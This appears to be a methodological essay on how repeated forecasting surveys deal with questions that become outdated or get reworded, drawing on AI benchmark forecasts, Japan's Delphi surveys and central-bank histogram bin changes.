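A question about a benchmark score is easier to settle than one about feasibility, but a new model can make it out of date within weeks. When LEAP's eighth wave opened, the record on METR's benchmark of software tasks was 1.5 hours at 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours by December, and this result had already raised it by 1.6. It also exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but not the superforecasters' 3.5.

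The AI Digest's survey about 2025 ran into the same difficulty. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. The best score of 2025 was 40.7%, so people who answered early had to foresee a rise of 39 points, and those who answered late a rise of only 17. The median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combines forecasts made from different starting scores. The AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish, and compares the two groups for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research tasks. Any survey can make this comparison if it records when each person answered.

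The same survey also gave an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, based partly on a number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14 billion from the old figure and $19 billion from the newer one. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error.

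Some benchmarks become outdated between one yearly survey and the next. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. If a survey had asked in the spring whether any model would reach 90% by the end of the year, the answer would now depend on which setup counted, which few people would have thought to specify.

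A score also depends on which models have been tested. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, and the result was 1.13. That score came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that two other models would have scored higher.

### When the benchmark changes

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models can do nearly everything in them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 50% success by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that less than two months later METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval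 contains the forecast's entire range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the measurement could not show whether AI still fell short of the forecast or had already passed it.

METR responded by moving to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026. METR (2026) retested 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Retesting links the old results to the new ones. Opinion surveys can't create this kind of link, because nobody can go back and ask the experts of 2019 a new question. However, METR left out models that were no longer publicly available and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, that would have needed major changes to run. The early part of the series therefore has the weakest link to the new tasks.

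METR changed its tasks again in November, in a report whose title describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). LEAP's panelists made their end-of-2026 forecasts in the spring, before this change. Unless the question specifies a version of the benchmark, the final number will partly reflect the new tasks.

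Organizers can reduce the damage by asking about growth instead of a threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the time AI takes to double its task length changed by less than 10% under every alternative method. The task lengths were less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to METR's May result, it would rise from 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, well above the median expert forecast for December.

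Growth rates are also imperfect, because a tenfold increase in task length is a bigger achievement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Organizers who replace a 30-minute threshold with one of 5 hours may be setting a much harder test than they would expect from a tenfold increase.

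### Choosing what to do with an achieved item

Organizers can keep an achieved item as a check on respondents' knowledge. The poker item is useful for this because the evidence is clear, and the share of people who answer zero shows how many know it has been achieved. But keeping every achieved item leaves fewer estimates for the other tasks. If ten of ESPAI's 39 tasks are settled, about one of the four tasks each respondent gets has already been achieved. Without those ten, each remaining task would get about 336 estimates instead of 250, and its margin of error would shrink by about 14%. Two or three checks would be enough. The organizers shouldn't discard the other forecasts of people who fail them, since a robotics researcher who missed the news about poker may still know a great deal about robots that fold laundry.

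They can also *ask first whether the task has already happened*, and request a forecast only from those who say no. This suits tasks on which informed people disagree, such as the history essay. Organizers can then track the share who say yes from wave to wave. But the forecasts come from a shrinking group with the strictest standards or the least knowledge. Suppose 60 of 100 people say AI can already write the essay, and the other 40 say five years on average. In the next wave, 90 say it can, and the remaining ten say eight years on average. The average forecast has risen from five years to eight, although counting each yes as zero years would show a fall from 2.0 years to 0.8. A report should therefore give both the share and the forecast. Because the extra question may affect the answers, organizers should try it on half the sample first.

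When the evidence is strong, organizers can *retire the item and publish the date it came true*, a choice that organizers of repeated Delphi studies also face. They should say what happened, who decided that it counted, and which wording they used. Levermore's interval of 7 to 15 shows that one judge is not enough for a list like ESPAI's. A workable rule would be to retire a task only if several judges agree and at least 90% of respondents say it has happened. The published date stays in the average, so the trend still includes tasks that were achieved early.

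Finally, organizers can *replace the item with a harder one* and report the two as separate series. This works best if the harder item is already in the survey when the easier one comes true. ESPAI added the long-unsolved problem in 2023 while keeping the items on the Putnam and the publishable theorems. LEAP's eighth wave also paired its forecast for the end of 2026 with a successor, the date by which AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

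Organizers who choose a replacement only after an item has come true will tend to pick something AI is still bad at, so human-level AI will seem to stay equally far off. They can prevent this by setting several levels at the start, such as tasks of one hour, one day, one week and one month, and asking about each until it is met. The survey may still run out of unmet levels. ESPAI's item on long-unsolved problems was one of the hardest on its list, and it lasted three years before coming true.

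## How repeated Delphi studies revise and retire topics

ESPAI's organizers have never dropped a task, but organizers of Delphi studies have been rewording and retiring questions for half a century. They start by listing *topics*, which are short statements of future events. In the first round, panelists typically give the year they expect each event to happen. They answer anonymously, which makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the others. Before the next round, they see a summary of the answers, which usually gives the median and the range containing the middle half. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete.

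When organizers repeat a whole study years later, they revise the list of topics and recruit mostly new people. Changes in the answers between rounds of one study should show the effect of the feedback, and changes between editions should show the effect of several years of events, but rewording a topic can spoil either comparison.

### Rewording between rounds

Panelists often say in the first round that a topic is vague, and the organizers rewrite it before the second. The answers may then move closer together even if nobody has changed their mind.

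Suppose ten experts forecast when "robots will care for elderly people at home". Five imagine the first few homes and answer 2030. The other five imagine half of all homes and answer 2045, so the middle half of the answers spans 15 years. When the organizers add "in at least half of homes", all ten answer 2045 and the range shrinks to zero. The experts had agreed from the start, but the narrower range could be mistaken for a consensus produced by feedback. Organizers can also create agreement by making a topic vaguer. Nearly everyone on a panel may accept "in the coming decades" even if half of them reject "by 2035".

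Answers converge to some extent even when the wording stays the same. In Japan's tenth national survey, the same people answered the same questions twice. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the median date changed for about 20% of topics, mostly to two or three years later, and that the range of answers narrowed for about half. So if a study rewords its topics and half of the ranges narrow, feedback between rounds could be enough to explain the narrowing. Dropout could also narrow the range if people with unusual views are more likely to leave. In the next Japanese survey, the number of respondents fell from 6,697 in the first round to 5,352 in the second, according to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019).

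Organizers can avoid some rewording by drafting topics carefully. *The Construction of Delphi Event Statements* (Salancik, Wenger and Helfer, 1971) found that experts agreed most on statements of about 20 to 25 words. However, agreement is a poor test of a topic, because experts can also agree on a vague one. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends writing short, clear and balanced questions and repeating them until the answers are stable, which usually takes about three rounds.

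*Stability* means that the answers hardly change from one round to the next. Dajani, Sincoff and Talley (1979) argued that organizers should check for stability before they look for agreement, since a panel can be firmly and permanently split. A simple measure compares the number of panelists who chose each answer:

change = ½ × (sum of the differences in each count) ÷ number of panelists

If 20 experts split 6, 8 and 6 between three decades in one round and 5, 10 and 5 in the next, the differences add up to 4. Half of that is 2, or 10% of the panel, because each expert who moves is counted twice. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) treated any change below 15% as stable. The measure misses panelists who swap answers, so organizers should also compare individual responses. It means little if the wording changes between rounds, because the two counts then concern different questions. A reworded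 topic therefore needs at least two rounds with the new wording before its stability can be measured.

Readers can check a Delphi study's revisions only if they know what changed. ACCORD, a 2024 guideline for reporting consensus studies in medicine, recommends that researchers list the items they modified or removed and explain when and why.

### What Japan's organizers kept

Japan has repeated a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has been responsible for it since the fifth edition. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that each survey looks about 30 years ahead and that the number of topics grew from 644 in the first to 1,149 in the fifth. For the twelfth and most recent survey, eight expert subcommittees chose about 836 topics, according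 to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

The organizers replace much of the list each time. Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues report in *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* that of the 1,072 topics in the 1997 edition, 380 were identical to topics in the fifth survey, 233 were modified and 459 were new. If each retained or modified topic came from a single older one, the organizers had dropped 536 of the fifth survey's topics, or 47%. The Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所) reports in *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) that another 384 topics disappeared between the sixth and seventh surveys.

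Only a third of the fifth survey's topics appeared word for word in the sixth. If that rate held for three editions, about 40 of the 1,149 would remain unchanged. The number is probably higher because some topics keep recurring, but the loss is still far greater than in ESPAI.

When organizers of the Japanese surveys modify a topic, they usually raise its target or move it to a later stage. Topics end in a standard phrase that gives the stage: scientific explanation, development, practical use or widespread use. The organizers can therefore update a topic by changing little more than this phrase. Even that can disturb the series, as Yokoo's history of a topic on preventing the spread of cancer shows.

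| Survey | Wording | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (1977) | Practical use of techniques that prevent it | 1993 |
| 3rd (1982) | Development of effective measures against it | 1999 / 2003 |
| 4th (1987) | Same as the 3rd | 2002 / 2005 |
| 5th (1992) | Practical use of effective measures against it | 2007 / 2011 |
| 9th (2010) | Development of a drug that prevents it | 2023, and 2032 for general use |

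The third, fourth and fifth surveys each have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. The two fields' dates differed by three or four years each time, so changing who answers can shift a forecast as much as several years of research can.

Between the third and fourth surveys, the wording stayed the same and the expected dates slipped by three and two years. Over the next five years they slipped by five and six years, but the wording had changed from "development" to "practical use". The extra delay may reflect disappointment with cancer research or the wait between inventing a treatment and using it. In the ninth survey, experts put that wait at nine years, which would be more than enough to explain the difference. They were considering a drug in 2010, so the figure is only a rough guide to what experts thought in 1992.

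The ninth survey solved this better by giving one date for establishing the technology and another for its general use, so the topic can stay the same when the technology moves to the next stage.

A topic can also specify too much. From the fourth survey to the eighth, the topic was large, efficient solar cells made of amorphous silicon. In the ninth, it became thin-film solar cells of any material with an efficiency of at least 20%. The change was sensible, since a government planning its energy supply has little reason to care which material is used. But it also made the target easier to reach, so a change in the forecast date after the eighth survey is weak evidence of a change in experts' optimism.

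### Topics on AI

An organizer's choice of topics can leave a long gap in a series. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in the fourth edition, then 14, 10, 5, 1, 0, 6, 29 and 44 in the next eight editions. The edition with none was published in 2010, shortly before rapid progress in machine learning began. A keyword search misses topics that describe AI in other words, but the surveys provide little evidence of how Japanese experts' forecasts for AI changed over that decade.

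The experts' answers may have encouraged the organizers to drop one recurring topic, an AI chip that understands emotions. Its importance score fell from 64 in the sixth survey to 59 in the seventh and 49 in the eighth, after which the topic disappeared. Dropping it was reasonable for a survey meant to set research priorities, but it meant later surveys couldn't show whether experts would change their minds once AI improved.

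Repeating a topic can show how experts' views change. Japan's eleventh survey collected its first answers in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and NISTEP held a follow-up in 2021. Between the two, the importance of a very light sensor that quickly detects infections and can be used in places such as aircraft cabins rose from 1.00 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, according to Koiwai (2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*. The pandemic is an obvious explanation, though the mix of respondents may have changed.

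### Judging whether a topic has come true

Since the fifth survey, experts have also judged whether each of the oldest topics has been fully realized, partially realized or not realized. In the sixth survey, members of the subcommittees that set the new topics also judged the old ones. For the ninth, twelve expert panels judged them and found that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had been at least partially realized.

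Kuwahara and colleagues count a topic as partially realized if it describes several achievements and only some have happened, if it contains a vague term that leaves the result open to interpretation, or if people have met only part of a requirement. Of the second survey's 41 topics on health and medical care, 17% were fully realized and 83% were fully or partially realized.

The judges had assessed each of the first five surveys about 20 years after it took place. The figures below come from the Institute for Future Technology's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), except those for the second survey, which come from Kuwahara and colleagues. (The institute's chart gives 63% as partially realized in that survey, apparently because it used the combined figure for full and partial realization.)

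| Survey | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 3rd | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The combined share of fully and partly realized topics hardly changed, at 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth, while the share of fully realized topics fell by almost two thirds. Later topics may have been more ambitious or contained more conditions, any of which could fail. The judges may also have become stricter about what counts as full realization. The combined figure does not show this fall, so organizers should publish full and partial realization separately.

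Even a topic counted as fully realized may have been forecast for the wrong year. The ninth survey's panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to establish. A technology that experts expected in 1980 would count as realized even if it arrived in 2005. The 70% figure is therefore evidence that the organizers chose plausible topics, but it provides little information about how accurately the experts predicted dates.

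Judging the exact wording can be misleading too. One topic in the fourth survey was the widespread use of electronic newspapers, delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcast and scrambled to protect subscriptions. The judges called it unrealized because of low demand. By then people were reading newspapers on the internet, so the organizers had correctly foreseen electronic newspapers but were wrong about how they would be delivered.

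The Institute for Future Technology used a more careful procedure when it later assessed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Its researchers first looked for public evidence, such as press releases and news reports. They then sent the doubtful cases to a network of experts through an online questionnaire, and specialists made the final decisions in meetings and interviews. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least partially. Public evidence makes the clear cases easier to check, but someone still has to decide what counts as partial.

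### Who should decide that a question needs changing

There is a strong case for letting panelists decide whether a topic should be revised or retired, because they have to interpret its wording and they know their fields. In the eleventh survey, they could answer that a topic was "already realized" or "will not be realized", according to NISTEP's *「科学技術予測調査について」 参考資料* (2019). These answers let them report a problem without changing the question for everyone else.

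But a majority of panelists can be wrong about which topics are out of date. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock cloning from body cells in 2015. They answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned in this way, in February 1997. If asked whether to update the topic, they would probably have voted to leave it unchanged. Panelists may also have an interest in the result, since a topic that seems important could attract research money to their field. Within a study, panelists who suggest an edit after seeing the group's answers may be trying to bring the question closer to their own view.

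Organizers can see the whole questionnaire and know what it is for. Japan's surveys exist to inform government policy, and Cuhls (2016) notes that the country's "Innovation 25" strategy drew on their results. Before designing the seventh survey, NISTEP asked users of the sixth what they wanted, as Okamoto and Kuwahara (岡本 and 桑原, 2000) describe in *技術予測調査の利用状況と今後の調査への要望について*. Panelists would find it hard to weigh those needs against each other. But the gap in AI topics shows how easily organizers can follow current interests. Organizers who grade old topics while writing new ones can also replace the failed topics without saying so.

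Setting rules in advance makes both kinds of bias harder to introduce. For example, organizers could commit to rewording a topic only if at least a fifth of panelists report the same ambiguity before seeing anyone else's answers. Rules work less well over decades. The fifth survey included a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard that the internet overtook. If topics were retired only once they came true, this one would have stayed forever. The organizers could have added a rule to retire topics that most experts think will never happen, but that would also remove unpopular ideas that later succeed.

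Fixed rules matter most between rounds, when the organizers have already seen the first answers and could reword a topic until the panel agrees. Between editions, a committee has to use its judgment, but it should not be free to change the entire list. NISTEP could bar its subcommittees from changing or dropping 100 topics for several editions. Those topics would be only 12% of a questionnaire the size of the twelfth survey's, and the subcommittees could still rewrite the rest.

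## How central bank surveys repair breaks in their series

If organizers change a question without asking the old and new versions together, they can create a *series break*, a jump in the results caused by the change in measurement. Researchers then have to estimate the size of the jump. Economists have had to do this repeatedly for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), especially when its organizers changed the bins in their histogram forecasts.

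### What the width of a bin does

A forecast of 2% inflation doesn't show whether the forecaster would be surprised by 3%. Glas and Hartmann (2022) point out that economists increasingly regard forecasts without a measure of uncertainty as incomplete. Central bank surveys therefore also ask experts for histogram forecasts, and the standard deviation of each histogram measures the expert's uncertainty.

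Suppose the bins are half a percentage point wide. A forecaster gives 10% to inflation between 1.0% and 1.5%, 40% to each of the next two bins, and 10% to the bin from 2.5% to 3.0%. The simplest calculation places each bin's probability at its midpoint. The mean is then 2.0%, and

standard deviation = √(0.1 × 0.75² + 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 0.75²) = 0.40 points

If the organizers then make the bins one point wide, a careful forecaster adds up the old percentages and gives 50% to each of two bins. Another forecaster with the same beliefs is used to spreading percentages over four bins and uses four of the new ones.

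| Width of bins | Percentages | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.40 points |
| 1 point, careful forecaster | 50, 50 | 0.50 points |
| 1 point, same four percentages | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.81 points |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.50 comes from using the midpoints, and a better calculation almost removes it. Fitting a bell curve to the first histogram gives about 0.39, and fitting a triangle to the second gives 0.41. The rise to 0.81 is harder to correct because the forecaster's own answers now cover a wider range of inflation than before.

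Real forecasters behave like a mixture of the two. In 2014, the US SPF halved the width of its inflation bins, so careful forecasters should have used about eight bins instead of four. Glas and Hartmann found that the average number used rose only to five. One likely reason is that few forecasters have a model that produces the percentages. In a 2023 survey of euro-area forecasters, described in the ECB's *Forecast processes and methodologies* (2024), over 75% of probability distributions were essentially based on judgment, compared with 40% of point forecasts.

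### Changes to the US survey since 1968

The Philadelphia Fed's documentation lists seven sets of bins for GDP price inflation, a measure of price changes across the whole economy.

| Surveys | Number of bins | Width | Lowest bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 Q4 to 1973 Q1 | 15 | 1 point | Below −3% | 10% or more |
| 1973 Q2 to 1974 Q3 | 15 | 1 point | Below −1% | 12% or more |
| 1974 Q4 to 1981 Q2 | 15 | 1 point | Below 3% | 16% or more |
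| 1981 Q3 to 1985 Q1 | 6 | 2 points | Below 4% | 12% or more |
| 1985 Q2 to 1991 Q4 | 6 | 2 points | Below 2% | 10% or more |
| 1992 Q1 to 2013 Q4 | 10 | 1 point | Below 0% | 8% or more |
| Since 2014 Q1 | 10 | 0.5 points | Below 0% | 4% or more |

The data files identify these bins only by number, so users have to look up the ranges in the documentation. In 1968, for example, bin 1 meant inflation of at least 10%, but today it means at least 4%. A plot of bin 1 over time would therefore mix forecasts for five different thresholds.

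The histogram for economic output changed even more. It covered growth in nominal output, which includes inflation, until mid-1981 and growth in real output after that. In 1992 the survey also switched from gross national product (GNP), which counts what a country's residents and companies produce, to gross domestic product (GDP), which counts what is produced within its borders. In the same quarter, the organizers halved the bin width and increased the number of bins from six to ten. Because the 1992 changes happened together, nobody can separate their effects by comparing the surveys just before and after.

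Some changes are easy to handle. The survey has used ten base years for real output, and the Philadelphia Fed leaves old forecasts in their original units. But each round records the latest known value in the same units as the forecasts, so researchers can calculate expected growth from a single round. If the latest value is 4,000 and a forecaster expects 4,100, expected growth is 2.5%. If a new base year turns these figures into 5,000 and 5,125, expected growth is still 2.5%.

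The Philadelphia Fed has also filled gaps in the data. Forecasters did not give figures for real output before mid-1981, but they did forecast nominal output and the price index, so the bank divides each person's nominal output forecast by their price index forecast. When the bank took over the survey in 1990, it was too late to run the second-quarter wave. It sent out that form with the next one and asked people to complete it only if they had a written record of their forecasts from three months earlier. This avoided relying on memory, but only nine people completed the form, which is a very small sample.

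Other mistakes are harder to repair. Before mid-1981, the histograms normally covered the current year, but in 14 surveys, mostly in the fourth quarter, they covered the following year. Forecasters know much less in November about next year than about the year that is nearly over, so anyone who missed the switch would mistake it for a sudden jump in uncertainty. In the first quarters of 1985 and 1986, the form asked for annual forecasts of the previous and current years instead of the current and following ones. The Philadelphia Fed doesn't know whether the histograms in those surveys had the same error, and statistical adjustment can't make up for the missing record.

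Until 2014 the survey also had an ambiguous question about the average "return to 10-year Treasury bonds" over the next ten years. The phrase could mean the return from buying a bond now and holding it to maturity, or the average return on bonds bought throughout the decade. The survey now asks for the average yield and explains how to calculate it. The Philadelphia Fed warns that the change "may or may not" have caused a break in the series. It asks this question only once a year and did not ask both versions together, so there is little evidence either way.

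After another change to the bins for real GDP growth and unemployment, the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2024 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) warned that comparisons with the previous survey's histograms were "not possible". This is largely right for unemployment, because one new bin runs from 3.7% to 4.2%, across the old boundary at 4.0%, so neither version can be derived exactly from the other. The warning is too strict for GDP growth, because the three central bins, including the one from 1.5% to 2.4%, kept their widths and held about 90% of the probability.

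### Correcting the 2014 break

Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, estimated how much the narrower inflation bins introduced in 2014 lowered measured uncertainty. They first had to rule out a real fall in uncertainty at the time of the change.

Since 2007 the same survey had also collected histograms for two measures of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices. The bins for these questions had always been half a point wide. If forecasters had really become more certain about inflation in 2014, their uncertainty about core inflation should have fallen too. Instead, it rose by an average of about 0.01 points between 2010–2013 and 2014–2019, and a joint test found no significant difference. Actual inflation did not become noticeably steadier around 2014 either.

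Knüppel and Pavlova therefore attributed the whole drop in measured uncertainty about GDP prices to the bins. They described the effect with the formula

measured standard deviation = *c* × *x*^γ

where *x* is the bin width, *c* depends on the forecasters' real uncertainty, and γ (gamma) shows how strongly width affects the answers. If γ is 0, width has no effect, as most earlier studies assumed. If γ is 1, forecasters ignore the width completely, like the one in the example who always used the same four percentages. The estimate was 0.56, with a standard error of 0.03. Halving the bins therefore multiplied measured uncertainty by 0.5^0.56, or 0.68, a fall of about a third.

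Most forecasters seem to have adjusted partially to the new bins. When Knüppel and Pavlova estimated γ for each forecaster, most values clustered around 0.6, so the average of 0.56 probably doesn't come from combining a group that adjusted fully with one that ignored the new bins.

To correct the series, they divide each measured standard deviation by *x*^γ, which converts everything to one-point bins.

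| Period | Bin width | Multiply measured uncertainty by |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 Q3 to 1991 Q4 | 2 points | 0.68 |
| 1992 Q1 to 2013 Q4 | 1 point | 1 |
| Since 2014 Q1 | 0.5 points | 1.47 |

For example, the correction would change measured standard deviations of 0.90, 0.61 and 0.41 in the three periods to about 0.6 each. Without it, forecasters would appear to have become more than twice as certain.

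The bins for GDP growth have had unequal widths since 2020. The central bin remained one percentage point wide, but the widest closed bins were six points wide. Knüppel and Pavlova calculate each quarter's uncertainty twice, once with the actual widths and once as if every bin were one point wide. They use the ratio of the two results as that quarter's average bin width in the formula.

### How far to trust the correction

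The correction is designed to remove the 2014 break, so a smooth line there isn't evidence that it works. The 1992 change is a better test because the estimate of γ uses no data from that time. Knüppel and Pavlova found that the correction also removed the visible 1992 drops for inflation and GDP growth. This is encouraging, but the number of bins changed too, and any real change in uncertainty that year would also have affected the result.

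The method assumes that γ is the same across decades, for both inflation and GDP growth, and for any number of bins, but γ may well vary. Knüppel and Pavlova cite a household survey by Becker and colleagues in which halving the bins reduced the standard deviation from 3.08 to 1.84 points, which implies a γ of 0.74. With that value, the multiplier since 2014 would be 1.67 instead of 1.47. Households may use histograms differently from professional forecasters, but the comparison suggests the uncertainty about γ is larger than its standard error.

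Other corrections need different assumptions. Some researchers merge narrow bins into wide ones, which works if forecasters adjust their percentages carefully, but the experience of 2014 shows that many don't. Merging also works badly for GDP growth since 2020, because the bin edges before and after that year's change coincide only at −3%, 0% and 4%. In normal times, nearly every forecast would fall in the merged bin from 0% to 4%. Another method removes the average difference between periods with different bins, but it also removes any real change in uncertainty between those periods.

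Correcting the series changes what it shows about the past. Uncertainty about GDP prices seems much higher before 1992 than afterwards in the original figures, but at most slightly higher in the corrected ones, which also show above-average uncertainty since 2020. Uncertainty about GDP growth still rises at the start of the pandemic, but much less. The correction also makes it clearer that uncertainty about growth did not rise noticeably in most recessions, although economists commonly link uncertainty with recessions. Knüppel and Pavlova warn that earlier conclusions about forecasters' overconfidence may also be wrong, because narrower bins make forecasters look more certain.

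A consistent series can still give the wrong level of uncertainty. Knüppel and Pavlova compare the histograms with actual forecasting errors, using the rule

average variance = average squared error of the combined forecast + disagreement among forecasters

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and disagreement is the variance of the forecasters' individual means. For inflation forecasts made early in one year for the next, the two terms on the right average 1.06 and 0.44. They sum to 1.50, so the typical standard deviation should be about 1.22 points. The corrected figure is only about 0.82 with one-point bins, but would be about 1.21 with two-point bins.

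The paper therefore proposes bins two points wide for those forecasts, narrowing to one point by the fourth quarter for forecasts of the current year. This might make the histograms more valid as measures of uncertainty, but it would break the series again. The target is also uncertain because it leaves out 2022, when inflation was unusually high. Including that year would raise it from 1.22 to 1.43 points.

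### Open-ended bins in the euro-area survey

The European Central Bank (ECB) has had more trouble with the range of its bins than with their width. The open-ended bins at either end, such as "5% or more", have caused problems in three crises.

In the fourth quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, the ECB's lowest bin for GDP growth was "less than −1.0%". Forecasters who expected a fall of 2% had to use the same bin as those who expected 5%. The organizers later added half-point bins below that, including one from −5.5% to −5.1% that appears in the ECB's data for 2009.

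The pandemic caused the same problem on a larger scale. In the second quarter of 2020, the average forecast for GDP growth that year fell from 1.1% to −5.5%, according to investingLive's *ECB releases the results of its latest survey of professional forecasters*. The ECB (2020) reported sharp changes in inflation and unemployment expectations too. It changed the intervals in that round, and its GDP intervals now include two-point steps down to −15% and up to 10%.

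In the second quarter of 2022, forecasters in the ECB's survey expected inflation to average 6.0% that year, but the highest bin was "4.0% or more" (ECB, 2022). In the next round, the organizers split this bin and made "5.0% or more" the highest. By then the average forecast for 2022 had risen to 7.3% (ECB, 2022), so the new bins added little detail to forecasts for that year. They were more useful for 2023 and 2024, for which forecasters expected 3.6% and 2.1%.

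An open bin has no midpoint, so researchers have to assume where it ends. Many treat it as twice as wide as the bin next to it. A forecaster who puts all their probability in "5.0% or more" would then seem to expect inflation between 5% and 6%, with a mean of 5.5%. The standard deviation would be 0.2 points if researchers fit a triangular distribution. But the forecaster might expect 7.3% and consider anything from 5% to 10% possible.

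This can also distort the ECB's measure of the balance of risks, which subtracts forecasters' average point forecast from the mean of their combined histogram. For this forecaster, the measure would be 5.5 − 7.3, or −1.8 points, wrongly suggesting a strong chance that inflation would be lower than forecast. The ECB urged caution about a fall in the measure in 2022 because forecasters had put more probability in the top bin.

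### Rebuilding old bins

Researchers can rebuild old bins from new ones if their edges match. To get the probability for the old inflation bin "4.0% or more", they add the probabilities for 4.0–4.4%, 4.5–4.9% and "5.0% or more". They can't split an old bin into new ones, because nobody recorded how forecasters would have divided its probability.

For GDP, the extended lower bins add up to the 2008 bin "less than −1.0%". But the pandemic bins can't be combined to match the later "less than −6.0%" bin, because one of them runs from −7.0% to −5.1%. The organizers could have avoided this by keeping a bin edge at −6%.

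Even when the edges of the old and new bins match, the new bins may have influenced the answers. A forecaster who gives 10% to "4.0% or more" might give 5% to each of three smaller bins covering the same range, for a total of 15%. The ECB could test for this by giving half its panel the old bins when it introduces new ones, though its panel is small.

The ECB's data files make it less likely that researchers will accidentally mix old and new intervals, because each interval has its own code. For example, "4.0% or more" is F4_0, and "4.0–4.4%" is F4_0T4_4 (ECB, 2022). In the US files, the meaning of bin 1 depends on the year. The ECB also asks for a separate point forecast, which gives researchers a series that does not depend on the bins.

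### When the forecast target changes

Until late 1990, the US SPF's bond yield question concerned a rate that the US Treasury produced mainly for its own use. Many forecasters did not follow this rate and gave forecasts for similar ones, which could differ by as much as half a percentage point. The Philadelphia Fed then replaced it with a well-known yield published by the rating agency Moody's, and it considers the series consistent only from that point. The new question was clearly better, but a simple conversion can't repair the old answers because forecasters had been predicting different rates.

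The survey's forecasts of corporate profits have a similar break in 2006. The old measure jumped whenever tax law changed the rules on depreciation, so the organizers switched to one that adjusts for this. Again, the documentation does not mention a period in which forecasters forecast both measures.

In 2007 the organizers handled inflation differently. The survey already asked about the consumer price index (CPI), and they added the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which measures consumer prices in another way. They kept both, so every wave since then has contained a bridge. The Philadelphia Fed's figures for early 2024 show why this helps:

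| Average inflation over ten years | First quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CPI | 2.24% | 2.33% |
| PCE | 2.00% | 2.10% |

Forecasts of CPI and PCE inflation both rose by about 0.1 percentage points between the two surveys. If the organizers had replaced the CPI question with the PCE question in the second survey, the inflation forecast would have appeared to fall from 2.24% to 2.10%. The ECB likewise kept its question on overall inflation when it added one on inflation without food and energy in 2016.

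### Why AI surveys are harder to repair

Knüppel and Pavlova could use 40 quarterly surveys from 2010 to 2019, 16 from before the bins changed and 24 from after. A yearly survey would take 40 years to reach that number. ESPAI had only four waves between 2016 and 2024, and AI changed so much between them that it would be hard to argue that researchers' beliefs had stayed the same.

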